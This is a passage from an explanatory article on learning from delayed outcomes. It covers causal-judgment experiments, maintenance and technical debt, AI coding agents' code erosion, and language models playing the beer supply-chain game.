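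Students who coped well with delays in one of these tasks tended to cope well in the other, but neither skill was related to how strongly they preferred a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later. Failing to trace a delayed outcome to an earlier action therefore doesn't seem to be a form of impatience, although the choices about money were hypothetical and the lack of a correlation is weak evidence.

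### Whether people really miscount

A delay could lower people's ratings in two ways. People may treat a late outcome as evidence that the action matters, but as weaker evidence than an immediate one. They should then gradually learn the connection if they see enough examples. Or they may count late outcomes as evidence that the action doesn't matter, as in the table of button presses. Then more examples shouldn't help, because people would miscount those too.

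In *Causal Induction from Continuous Event Streams*, Buehner and May (2009) tested these possibilities with an animated film of a tank driving across a training range. The tank rolled over 16 disks, and an explosion followed 8 or 12 times, after 0, 2 or 5 seconds. There were no other explosions, but the 23 viewers were told that unseen aircraft might be dropping bombs. They judged how likely explosions were when the tank rolled over a disk and when it didn't.

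As the delay grew, people gave lower estimates for explosions with a disk and higher estimates for explosions without one, as we would expect if they were miscounting. In three of the delayed conditions, viewers who had read that the disks might be landmines on average rated the disks as slightly protective of the tank.

Buehner and May acknowledge that their question was ambiguous. Five seconds after reaching a disk, the tank is no longer on it, so a viewer could truthfully answer that explosions rarely happened "when the tank rolled over" a disk. Even people who correctly rated the disks as the cause gave this pattern of estimates.

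Another 24 people saw films with 16, 24 or 32 disks. Their ratings averaged 60 out of 100 when the explosion was immediate and 31 when it was delayed by five seconds. Longer films didn't raise the ratings of delayed explosions. This is also consistent with a miscount, but some comparisons involved only six people, so a modest benefit from practice could have gone unnoticed.

People can also credit a delayed outcome to a different action. Buehner and May describe a 1987 experiment by Shanks and Dickinson in which people alternated between two keys. Both keys worked equally often, but one worked immediately and the other took four seconds. People rated the slow key much lower than the fast key, which they rated higher than its actual ΔP. They probably credited the fast key with some of the slow key's results. A manager who tries a slow remedy and a quick one in the same month could easily make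 the same mistake.

### Knowing that the effect takes time

People judge delayed effects much better when they expect the delay. In the first tank experiment, some viewers read that the disks might be sensors that launch a missile from several miles away. If their first film had a five-second delay, these viewers rated the disks almost correctly in that film and all the later ones. But the story didn't help viewers whose first film showed immediate explosions. Each of these groups had only about six people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

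People who expect a delay can find a late effect more convincing than an immediate one. Gong and colleagues describe an experiment by Buehner and McGregor in which people dropped a ball into an apparatus and a light came on. Those who knew the ball had to roll some way to reach a switch gave higher causal ratings when the light took a few seconds than when it came on at once.

How soon people expect an effect also determines which comparison they make. To judge whether an insecticide kept mosquitoes away, people in an experiment by Hagmayer and Waldmann compared fields with and without it. When the possible remedy was planting flowers, they looked at the number of mosquitoes a year later, without having to be told that flowers need time to grow. People may lack such knowledge about an unfamiliar action, and if they wrongly expect an immediate effect, they will look for it too early.

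Ruling out other causes also helps. Buehner and May showed some viewers a minute of the tank driving with no disks and no explosions, which suggested that explosions didn't happen by themselves. If the next film had a five-second delay, these viewers rated the disks as highly as when the explosion was immediate. As with the missile story, the benefit disappeared if they saw immediate explosions first.

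### Steady delays and signals

Suppose a driver flashes the headlamps at a red traffic light, and it turns green ten seconds later. If this happens every time, the driver has good reason to suspect a connection, but if the light sometimes changes after two seconds and sometimes after thirty, it could easily be a coincidence. Greville and Buehner used this example in a 2010 paper. They found that people rated the causal connection between an action and its outcome as stronger when delays varied between 4.5 and 7.5 seconds than when they varied between 3 and 9, although the average was six seconds in both cases. Greville (2011) explains in a doctoral thesis that a constant delay lets people predict when the effect will come.

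People prefer a steady delay to a variable one, which is a problem for the idea that they simply give an action less credit the longer its outcome takes. Suppose the credit is 1/(1 + D), where D is the delay in seconds. If two outcomes each take six seconds, the total credit is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. If one takes three seconds and the other nine, the total is 1/4 + 1/10, or 0.35. On this theory, people should prefer the variable delay.

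A signal during the wait can help too, though not always. In *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance*, Alcalá, Kirkden and colleagues (2022) had 81 students defend a city by pressing the space bar to shoot at alien mushrooms. Successful shots caused an explosion two or six seconds later. In some rounds the sky also turned grey for half a second, starting 1.5 seconds after each successful press. These are the average number of presses in two minutes and the average rating of how strongly pressing caused explosions:

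| Delay | Grey sky | Presses | Rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | No | 36.7 | 65.6 |
| 2 seconds | Yes | 33.0 | 65.3 |
| 6 seconds | No | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| 6 seconds | Yes | 32.2 | 56.6 |

With the longer delay, the signal raised the ratings and the number of presses. With the shorter delay, people pressed a little less when they saw the signal, but their ratings hardly changed. So the signal didn't make them worse at judging the cause.

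In another experiment with a six-second delay, Alcalá and colleagues varied when the signal appeared. Ratings averaged 31 without a signal, 37 when it came near the end of the delay and 48 when it came near the beginning. A signal soon after the action seems to work best, perhaps because people treat the two as one event. The grey sky may also have helped by providing information. The instructions said that a flash could mean someone's weapon was firing, and in rounds where only two-thirds of the presses worked, the flash showed which ones had. Similarly, an order confirmation shows someone waiting for a delivery that the order went through.

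### What seconds can tell us about days

Five seconds can be enough to hide a cause, but people may still be able to trace an effect that takes a day, because a delay matters mainly in relation to how often other things happen. If an unrelated outcome occurs every ten seconds on average, the chance of seeing at least one by coincidence is 18 percent during a two-second delay and 39 percent during a five-second delay. If unrelated outcomes occur only every 25 seconds on average, the chance during a five-second delay is also 18 percent.

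Gong and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue that people are often right to favour quick causes. Most of the laboratory tasks lengthened the delay without changing the rate of unrelated outcomes or the observation time, so the evidence for the slow cause really was weaker. Lagnado and Speekenbrink avoided this in a 2010 task about seismic waves and earthquakes. They gave people proportionally more time to watch the slower causes and made unrelated earthquakes proportionally rarer, and people then judged fast and slow causes similarly. Rats have learned connections across delays of up to 16 minutes when researchers lengthened the training to match.

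Zhang and Rottman tested much longer delays with 200 people, who used their phones to follow an imaginary treatment for 16 days. Each day, participants learned whether they had "taken" the medicine and then, either immediately or about 3, 9 or 21 hours later, whether they had pain. They had to predict the pain before learning about it, without a reminder of whether they had taken the medicine. Half of them saw the numbers in the first table of this section, and the other half saw the reverse, with a ΔP of −0.5.

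In the second half of the study, people with longer delays made predictions that depended less on the medicine. But by the end, everyone had learned whether it helped or hurt, and the groups did not differ significantly on three of the four final measures. The fourth was memory of how often each combination had occurred, which may have been slightly worse after longer delays. People can therefore learn from an outcome that comes almost a day later, though it may take them longer.

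However, this study removed the difficulty that causes the miscount. Each day had one possible cause and one outcome, and the outcome came at a set time, so participants only had to remember the dose, not work out which dose went with which pain. They also wrote a short story about each event, which may have made it easier to remember. In the tank experiments, by contrast, viewers had little to remember but had to decide which explosion belonged to which disk.

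Outside the laboratory, a longer delay usually brings both problems. Someone with a stomach ache has to remember yesterday's meals and also decide which one caused it. The number of meals may matter more than the number of hours. Zhang and Rottman note that some researchers attribute poor learning to these intervening events rather than to the delay itself. A gardener who uses one fertilizer and waits six weeks may have an easier task than a programmer tracing a fault that appears an hour after forty colleagues changed the code.

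Even two possible causes can be difficult to judge. In *Causal Learning with Two Causes over Weeks*, Willett and Rottman asked people to judge two causes of the same outcome, as a patient might after starting two new medicines. If only one medicine works but the patient usually takes both on the same days, the other will look effective too, unless the patient compares days that differ only in whether they took it. Zhang and Rottman (2021) write in *Causal Learning With Delays Up to 21 Hours*, an earlier report of their phone study, that people who saw the evidence over many days could identify the stronger cause but didn't make this adjustment for the weaker one. People who saw all the evidence within minutes did adjust, but the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. This experiment also had no delay between cause and effect. Nobody seems to have tested delays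 of hours together with several competing causes, which is the situation people most often face.

Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, report that people noticed when a cause grew stronger or weaker over a long period, as when a medicine starts to work better. Existing theories of causal learning didn't predict this.

### Learning what to do from late results

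In the tasks described so far, people only had to judge a cause. When they also have to choose the next action, they can compound a mistaken judgment, because it affects what they try next and therefore what evidence they get.

Gibson (2000), in *Feedback Delays*, asks how decision makers can learn not to buy a new car every time the garage is empty. A buyer who does this ignores the supply line, which is the cars already ordered but not yet delivered. When several cars arrive, the buyer has to trace them to decisions made weeks earlier.

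The problem is harder when an action has an immediate cost and a later benefit. Suppose a factory has 40 working hours a week, and each hour spent on production makes ten units. An hour spent on maintenance makes nothing now but adds 15 units to output four weeks later. The manager tries ten hours of maintenance in the first week:

| Week | Hours of maintenance | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 300 |
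| 2 | 0 | 400 |
| 3 | 0 | 400 |
| 4 | 0 | 400 |
| 5 | 0 | 550 |

The factory makes 2,050 units in five weeks, compared with 2,000 if it had done no maintenance. But a manager who credits each week's output to that week's work will compare the 300 units made in the maintenance week with an average of about 438 in the other weeks. Maintenance then looks like a mistake, and the other weeks get the credit for the extra output it made possible.

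The manager needs to know how long the delay is, not just that there is one. If they guess that maintenance takes two weeks to pay off, they will check week 3, find nothing unusual, and credit the jump in week 5 to the extra production in week 3. To judge the maintenance correctly, they have to look four weeks ahead and remember the 100 units lost at the start.

Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, studied this problem by simulating four learning procedures, ranging from simple to quite sophisticated, that had to divide resources between activities. All four could reliably find the best division, but wrong assumptions about the delay hindered them. In *Three essays on modeling dynamic organizational processes*, Rahmandad (2005) reports that such assumptions could greatly impede learning however rational the learner was. Even a clever learner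 is working from faulty data if it matches results to the wrong actions.

These were simulations, so they show what a wrong assumption can do but not how often people make one. People in Rahmandad and Gary's service-firm experiment may have had this problem, but their preference for quick returns when delays were long could have other causes, such as uncertainty about whether the slower strategy would ever produce returns.

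Once people settle on a poor action, they may never find out that it is poor. The factory manager who gives up maintenance after one bad week gets no more evidence about whether it works. *The effect of capability building and capability erosion delays on learning* describes this as under-sampling, meaning that people too rarely try options whose benefits come later. Even a manager who kept up maintenance for three weeks would see only losses. To test it fairly, the manager would have to decide in advance to continue for at least five weeks and ignore the low output until then.

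## Weighing a quick gain against a growing cost: technical debt

The factory manager who tries maintenance sees the downside at once and the benefit four weeks later, whereas a programmer who takes a shortcut gets the benefit first. Suppose a shop's website has to accept a second currency by Friday. The programmer could reorganize the code that handles prices, which would take a week, or copy it and change the currency in the copy, which would take an afternoon. The copy works, but from then on anyone who changes how the site calculates prices has to make the change twice.

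Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work they face later because they worked quickly instead of well. The term goes back to Ward Cunningham, who was building software for managing short-term investments. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), he compared releasing the first version of some code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up development if programmers soon pay it back by rewriting the code. The interest is the time they spend until then on code that isn't quite right. If they never rewrite it, the debt can bring a whole engineering organization to a "stand-still".

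Cunningham wasn't arguing against technical debt. The usual alternative was to design a program in detail before writing any code, which he likened to paying the full price up front.

### When the shortcuts stop paying

Technical debt is a stock that shortcuts add to and repairs reduce, and its size determines how much extra time later changes take. A team that takes fewer shortcuts than last year but makes no repairs still ends the year with more debt than it started with.

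The comparison with a loan is imperfect. A bank charges interest whatever the borrower does, but the copied price code creates no extra work if nobody ever changes it again. Programmers also have to guess how much extra work the copy will create, whereas a borrower knows the interest rate.

Here is an example with invented figures. A programmer works 20 days a month and takes one shortcut every month. Each shortcut saves 5 days in that month and adds 0.4 days of work to every later month, and the programmer never repairs any. By month n there are n − 1 earlier shortcuts, so the balance for that month is

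5 − 0.4(n − 1)

Adding up the balances from month 1 to month n gives the running total:

5n − 0.4 × n(n − 1)/2 = 5n − 0.2n(n − 1)

| Month | Extra work from earlier shortcuts (days) | Balance for the month (days) | Running total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +5.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | +3.0 | 24.0 |
| 13 | 4.8 | +0.2 | 33.8 |
| 14 | 5.2 | −0.2 | 33.6 |
| 20 | 7.6 | −2.6 | 24.0 |
| 26 | 10.0 | −5.0 | 0 |
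| 27 | 10.4 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| 36 | 14.0 | −9.0 | −72.0 |

The monthly balance turns negative in month 14, but the running total doesn't fall below zero until after month 26. A manager who asks whether the shortcuts have saved time so far will hear "yes" for a year after they start losing time.

Stopping also looks like a mistake at first. If the programmer gives up shortcuts after month 13, the 13 old ones still add 5.2 days of work a month, with no new savings to offset them. The balance in month 14 is −5.2 days, compared with −0.2 for a programmer who carries on. The programmer who stopped doesn't catch up until month 39.

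A shortcut can still be the right choice. In this example, each one saves time overall if the software stays in use for fewer than 13 more months. If the company plans to scrap the program after month 26, taking a shortcut every month saves no time overall, but working carefully for the first 13 months and then taking a shortcut in each of the last 13 saves 33.8 days.

These results depend on each shortcut adding 0.4 days a month. The balance would turn negative in month 27 if each shortcut added 0.2 days a month, and in month 8 if it added 0.8. *Technical Debt*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, argues that poor quality starts to slow real teams down within weeks, not months. *Measuring the Impact of Technical Debt on Development Effort in Software Projects* (2025), a plan for a study, still treats as an open question whether the extra work from a shortcut stays constant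 or grows as programmers put off repairs.

### How much time developers lose

The best-known figures come from Besker and colleagues, who had 43 developers report on their work over ten months. According to a summary in *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020), the developers sent in more than 470 reports and wasted 23 percent of their time on technical debt, mostly by doing extra testing, working out what the code did, and restructuring it. Existing debt and time pressure also forced them to knowingly add new debt, a reinforcing loop that the invented example leaves out.

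*Code Red* (2022) cites a higher estimate of up to 42 percent. It also reports that none of the companies Besker and colleagues interviewed had a clear strategy for tracking the wasted time. In its own data from 39 commercial codebases, developers spent more time resolving issues in low-quality code. This could be partly because difficult problems tend to produce messy code and also take longer to work on.

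The 23 percent figure depends on developers' own judgment of what counts as waste. They have to compare how long a task took with how long it would have taken in better code, which nobody observed. The figure also doesn't show that taking on the debt was a mistake. In the invented example, the programmer loses 24 percent of month 13 to old shortcuts, yet the running total is highest that month.

### Four reasons to take a shortcut

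A programmer who copies the price code may not realize how much work it will cause later. Or they may realize it but care much less about next year's work than this week's, or expect someone else to maintain the code. Copying may also be the right choice if the shop needs the second currency on Friday and will replace the website in six months. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, also notes that not all reasons for taking on debt are bad.

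These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| The programmer doesn't foresee the cost | Their forecasts of later work are too low, and a better forecast changes their decision |
| They foresee it but discount it | Their forecasts are accurate, but they give up many later days to save one now |
| Someone else will pay | They take fewer shortcuts in code they will maintain themselves |
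| The debt is worth it | The early gains outweigh the extra work by the time the software is retired |

The size of the debt can't separate them, because all four could leave a team with the same messy code.

### Do developers discount the future?

Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*, tested the second explanation with 33 developers at two large software companies in Greece. The developers imagined managing a project that was ahead of schedule. They could spend five days either on a feature planned for later or on adding a library, a package of ready-made code. The library would do nothing new for users, but it had a 60 percent chance of saving time over the rest of the project. The developers stated the smallest time saving that would make them choose the library, for projects lasting one, two, three, four, five and ten years.

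A saving of 8.3 days is enough to break even on average, since 60 percent of 8.3 is about 5. Answers ranged from 1 to 80 days, and most developers wanted a larger saving from a longer project. The researchers converted the answers into a yearly discount rate:

r = ln(F/P)/t

Here P is the saving a developer wants from a one-year project, F is the saving they want from a longer one, and t is how many years longer the second project is. A developer who answers 10 days for one year and 20 days for two years has a rate of ln 2, or 69 percent.

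In *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues (2019) reported that the median discount rate in this first study was about 70 percent at two years and about 40 percent at five, both far above ordinary interest rates. They repeated the questionnaire with 129 professionals and students in six countries. The median rate was again positive and fell as projects got longer, though individual answers ranged from 1 to 700 days.

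However, these rates may have little to do with impatience. A developer might expect the library to save more days in total on a longer project because it would be in use for longer. One of the Greek developers said the library had to give back the days "at least over every year". Someone who wants the library to save ten days for each year of the project would answer 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100. The formula turns those answers into rates of 69 percent at two years and 40 percent at five, almost exactly what the researchers reported.

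Another measure in the second study suggests that the typical German and British respondents may simply have understood the question differently. Fagerholm and colleagues divided each person's one-year answer by their answer for each longer project, plotted the results, and calculated the area under the line. Someone who wants the same total saving from every project scores 9, and someone who wants the same saving per year scores 2.43. The median score was 2.43 in Germany and 9 in the United Kingdom.

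In the second study, people who had been responsible for more areas of software work, such as testing, maintenance and project management, seemed to discount less. The median score was 2.46 for those with narrow experience, 4.26 for the middle group and 9 for those with broad experience. Age, training and years of work made no difference. Fagerholm and colleagues suggest that broad experience makes it easier to imagine distant outcomes. But the same doubt applies here, because broad experience could also make people more likely to read the question as asking about a total.

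There is less evidence on whether people take shortcuts because someone else will have to deal with the consequences. Becker and colleagues cite a study by Amanatidis and others in which developers were more willing to recommend repairing code in someone else's project than in their own. They may have found it easier to recommend work they wouldn't have to do. *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* summarizes another study, in which developers felt that their companies didn't reward timely repairs enough, and some said that repairs could break a working system. A developer with these concerns can foresee the problems that the code will cause and still leave it alone.

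### Firms that cut maintenance

Factories have a similar problem with maintenance, and their records show more of what happens afterwards. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of firms in industries such as cars, chemicals and telecommunications. It treats a firm's capability as a stock that grows with maintenance, training and better procedures, and shrinks as machines wear out and procedures become outdated.

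If a manager moves workers from maintenance to production, output rises at once, because there are more hours for production and machines no longer stop for servicing. The machines don't deteriorate immediately, so the firm has what Repenning and Sterman call a grace period. Then breakdowns increase, mechanics spend their time on emergency repairs, and planned maintenance falls further. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. In their software example, an engineer skips the documentation to finish on time and then has more trouble fixing bugs weeks later.

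Managers may not learn from this because they can't see where the extra output came from. Suppose they push for more work and get six more productive hours a week from each employee. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and less web surfing, and four come from skipped training and improvement work. A manager who credits all six to harder work overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. When output falls months later, the manager is likely to conclude that people are slacking again and apply more pressure.

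If managers don't foresee the cost, showing it to them should change what they do. The chemical company Du Pont tried this after a 1991 comparison with its competitors found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance than the industry leaders, relative to the value of its plants, but its equipment was available 10 to 15 percent less of the time. A team built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a game in which players could cut maintenance and watch the results. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at plants that adopted the programme, but rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that didn't.

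This suggests that many managers had not understood the delay. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because Repenning and Sterman don't describe any random assignment of plants, and the programme also set up teams to carry out improvements.

A BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, later used the same game. Its maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, which managers expected because they had seen it happen in the game. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team also stopped the plant from burning off butane. The fix took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. People on the team had known about the waste and how to stop it for eight years.

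People delayed even though they knew about the problem. Repenning and Sterman blame a belief that there was no time for improvements. They also found that firms tended to promote people who rescued troubled projects, so someone who quietly prevented a crisis had less to gain.

### Code written with AI

AI tools let programmers produce code much faster, so debt could build up faster too. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers compared changes in these projects with changes in 1,380 similar projects that hadn't.

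In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30 percent on average, code complexity rose by 42 percent, and both stayed high.

Debt probably wasn't the main reason for the slowdown, although it looks like what happens when a firm's grace period ends. The researchers estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel out the gain in speed. They think many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

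Some of the results are also less worrying than the averages suggest. The amount of duplicated code didn't rise significantly. Much of the increase in warnings came from the projects getting bigger, and Cursor had no significant effect on warnings once the researchers accounted for size and other changes. The code was still about 9 percent more complex than in comparable projects.

Complexity matters mainly if it slows down the next person to work on the code. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this with 151 people, 95 percent of them professional developers. About half added a feature to a recipe website, with or without an AI assistant. Each of the other 75 then extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI.

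They found no sign of harm. People who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes and the others took 173, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The quality of the final code didn't differ significantly either.

The experiment was fairly small, so it could reliably detect only large effects. Many participants took breaks and had to estimate how long they had worked. The tools dated from late 2024, and nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. Most importantly, each person extended the code only once. In the invented example, a single earlier shortcut takes up 0.4 days a month, which would be easy to miss, and the trouble comes from a dozen together.

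*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 15 AI models on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. At each stage after the first, the agent received new requirements and had to extend its own code without any memory of writing it. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python code and later has to add support for other programming languages. An agent that writes the first version for Python alone has to redo much of it.

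The researchers measured what they call erosion, which is high when most of a program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions (named blocks of code). They weighted each function by the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its length, then calculated the share of the total that came from functions with more than ten paths. They also measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, and compared the agents' code with 473 open-source projects:

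| | Agents' code | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

In one case, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It wrote nearly identical code for each of seven settings instead of one piece they could all share.

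The comparison with people is rough because the agents built new programs in a few large steps, while most of the human projects had grown through many smaller changes. This makes it hard to say how much faster the agents' code got worse. The test used models that were current in early 2026, and newer ones may write cleaner code.

Telling the agents to avoid bad habits lowered average erosion by 34 to 58 percent in the three models tested this way. The code was better from the start, but it usually still got worse from stage to stage, and the agents passed slightly fewer stages. The instructions reduced the starting stock of debt but did little to slow the inflow of new debt.

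It is less clear how much this debt slowed the agents down. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last, and the share of stages in which the agents got the core features right fell from 65 to 36 percent. Orlanski and colleagues also cite *EvoClaw*, another test of agents building on their own code, in which pass rates fell from 80 to 38 percent. But the programs were also getting bigger, and later requirements may have been harder. Researchers could isolate the effect of the debt by giving agents the same late task twice, once with their own eroded code and once with a clean version that does the same thing, and comparing the costs.

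## Language models on the same tasks

The coding agents in these tests run on language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions or choose actions. A company could also ask a language model how much stock to order, or let it place the orders. The model might make the same mistakes as people, or different ones.

### Models in all four seats

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which copies of one language model filled all four seats of the beer game. Each week, each copy received the costs and delays, its stock and backlog, its customer's latest order, and its own last order and delivery, and replied with the number of cases to order. The copies couldn't communicate, and customer demand doubled in week 5, as in Sterman's games.

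The researchers ran each team 30 times for 25 weeks without changing anything between runs. They compared the results with games played by more than 100 students at Georgia Tech, six of whose teams provide a 25-week comparison:

| Players | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
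| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Student teams | $6,239 | $14,755 | 90% |

The figures for students come from the costs listed for each team, although the paper reports a higher average of $6,739. The figures exclude a team that paid $79,879.

Two teams with very high costs raise the students' average. The median team's cost was about $3,530, lower than the average cost for GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen-3 4B did much better, with an average cost almost equal to the best student team's.

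The paper's best-known result, a cost reduction of up to 80 percent, comes from a 20-week version. Costs averaged $652 for a team of models that could see current customer demand and had a spending limit, compared with $3,207 for 11 student teams. The best student team's costs were $696, so a few bad teams can't explain the difference. With the same model and no help, costs were only $728. It isn't clear which model this was, because it is listed as Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B in the results table.

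These students may also be a weak standard. The costs of Sterman's original players over 36 weeks were about half of GPT-5 mini's over 25 weeks, but still ten times his benchmark. The games may have differed in some details, but a model can clearly beat the average student team and still order poorly.

### Agent bullwhip

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can place different orders in the same situation. Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for the way these differences grow along the supply chain and over time. They measure

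V(k, t) = the variance, across runs, of the order that player k places in week t

where k rises from the retailer to the factory. Agent bullwhip occurs when V(k, t) is greater than V(k − 1, t), so that orders differ more between runs for the player closer to the factory. It also occurs when V(k, t + 1) is greater than V(k, t), so that one player's orders differ more between runs as the weeks go by.

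The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns changes in orders from week to week within a game. Agent bullwhip concerns differences between runs in the same week's orders, when these are larger for the factory than for the retailer. A factory that orders 4, 40 and 0 cases in successive weeks has very unstable orders, but it shows no agent bullwhip if it orders the same amounts in every run. An example of agent bullwhip is a factory that orders 10 cases in week 15 of one run and 40 in week 15 of another, while the retailer orders 8 both times.

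With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, while the factory's differed a lot, especially in later weeks. The same thing happened when customers wanted four cases every week.

Long and colleagues use a simplified model of the supply chain to show how small differences can grow. Each player tries to keep enough beer in stock and on order to cover m weeks of forecast demand, and gives the latest order a weight of θ in the forecast. The player's target also varies at random, with variance σ². At each step toward the factory, the variance this adds to orders grows by a factor of at least

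g = 1 + 2mθ + 2m²θ²/(2 − θ)

If m is 3 and θ is 0.2, g is 2.6. The retailer's orders then have a variance of 2σ², and the factory's have a variance of at least

2σ²(1 + 2.6 + 2.6² + 2.6³) ≈ 56σ²

This is 28 times the retailer's variance, even though every player's target varies by the same amount. The calculation allows negative orders, so it is only a rough guide to the real game.

### Why voting didn't help

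Long and colleagues tried to reduce random variation by asking a model for each order 10 times, and later 100 times, and using its most common answer. The runs still differed widely, and some orders were still extreme. Using the median answer instead gave similar results.

The researchers conclude that the model lacks a sound way to decide how much beer to order. It overreacts to backlogs and fails to account for beer already on its way, so asking it again mostly produces the same faulty reasoning.

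That explains why voting didn't lead to good orders, but it doesn't fully explain why the runs still differed. A player who consistently followed a bad rule would make the same mistakes in every run. The vote must sometimes have been close, for example 35 answers for 10 cases and 34 for 20, so a few different answers could change the order. Once two runs differ slightly, the delays and the other players can enlarge the difference. In the simplified model, even cutting σ² by 90 percent would leave the factory's orders with almost three times the variance that the retailer's had before the cut.

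### Spending limits and further training

A spending limit worked better than voting. Long and colleagues limited each player's total spending to twice the total customer demand, which prevented very large orders during a shortage. In the 25-week game, this cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22 percent and its highest cost by 45 percent. The standard deviation fell from 26 to 12 percent of the average. The researchers knew the total demand when they set the limit, but a company would have to estimate it. Too low a limit could leave the company unable to serve its customers.

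They also trained Qwen-3 4B on simulated games with random customer demand. For each order, they added up the costs from that week to the end of the game and compared the total with the totals for the same player and week in other games. The training made orders that led to lower costs more likely. This method accounts for delayed effects, because an order placed in week 5 can get credit for preventing a shortage in week 9.

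After training, the average cost fell from $1,585 to $952 and the highest from $2,847 to $1,353. The standard deviation was 13 percent of the average, and no order reached 100 cases.

Training worked when one model learned from all four positions. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position, using only that position's costs, the team did worse than with no training. They think this happened because the separate models lacked information about costs across the whole supply chain. But their most successful version also scored each order by the player's own costs, so the main advantage may have come from training one model on the experience of all four positions.

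### More capable models

The models in these experiments were small or fairly old by late 2026. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models designed to reason at greater length order better. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with the simpler DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5 with GPT-4.1. Each team played 32 games of 20 weeks, with customers ordering between 0 and 8 cases a week. These are the average costs:

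| All four players | Only own stock shown | Everyone's stock shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $751 | $585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $487 | $407 |
| GPT-4.1 | $642 | $586 |
| GPT-5 | $567 | $412 |

The reasoning models had lower costs, but the bullwhip effect remained in every team. All the teams also gave beer on order less weight than beer in stock, as people do.

Jiang and colleagues found that showing everyone's stock helped all four teams. Long and colleagues found that information about stock and pending deliveries helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. Jiang and colleagues also told the models with shared information to make the best decisions for the whole system, so the instructions may explain some of the benefit and part of the difference between the studies.

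Replacing just one simple model with a reasoning model could raise the team's total costs. This happened when the reasoning model played the wholesaler, distributor or factory without shared information, even though its own costs fell. Jiang and colleagues describe this as self-interested behavior, but the models were instructed to minimize costs and received information only about their own position, so they may have had no way to detect the harm to the team. Edali and Yasarcan's simulated teams had a similar problem when a player followed the textbook rule.

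The problem seems to persist in newer results. *AutoVend* (October 2026) tested five agents on managing 20 vending sites for 180 simulated days, with delays between ordering and delivery. Four did worse than a simple inventory rule.

*SabreAgent* (2026) reports scores for three models on a set of ordering problems in which customers who find the shelf empty don't come back for the product. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast scored between 0.46 and 0.49 when they chose the orders themselves. Ordering with perfect knowledge of the future would have scored 0.87. Gemini scored 0.54 when it started from a formula's recommendation and adjusted it.

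A company could also have a model design the ordering rule and have ordinary software apply it. *SabreAgent* takes this approach, as does *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), which includes a problem with one warehouse and ten stores. A fixed rule always gives the same order in the same situation, so it can't produce agent bullwhip, though the rule can still be a bad one.

### Models as substitutes for human subjects

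Some researchers hope to use models as cheap substitutes for people in experiments. Such models should make the same mistakes as people, about as often. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave 11 older models the instructions from nine experiments on business decisions. The models reproduced many of the average effects, and the largest Qwen model matched the human results in seven of the nine experiments.

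The beer game was one of the hardest experiments to reproduce with language models. In the main test, only two of the 11 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, matched Croson and Donohue's finding that sharing inventory information steadies orders. With GPT-4, sharing information steadied the retailer's and wholesaler's orders, but the distributor and factory still placed some very large ones.

Even when models matched the average effect, their answers were usually less varied than people's. In one experiment, demand for a product could be anything from 1 to 300 units. The best order was 225 units for a product with a high profit margin and 75 for one with a low margin. People typically order too little of the high-margin product and too much of the low-margin one. GPT-4 did the same, ordering an average of 184 units of the high-margin product and 171 of the low-margin one. But the models tended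 to repeat a few numbers, while people's orders covered a much wider range.

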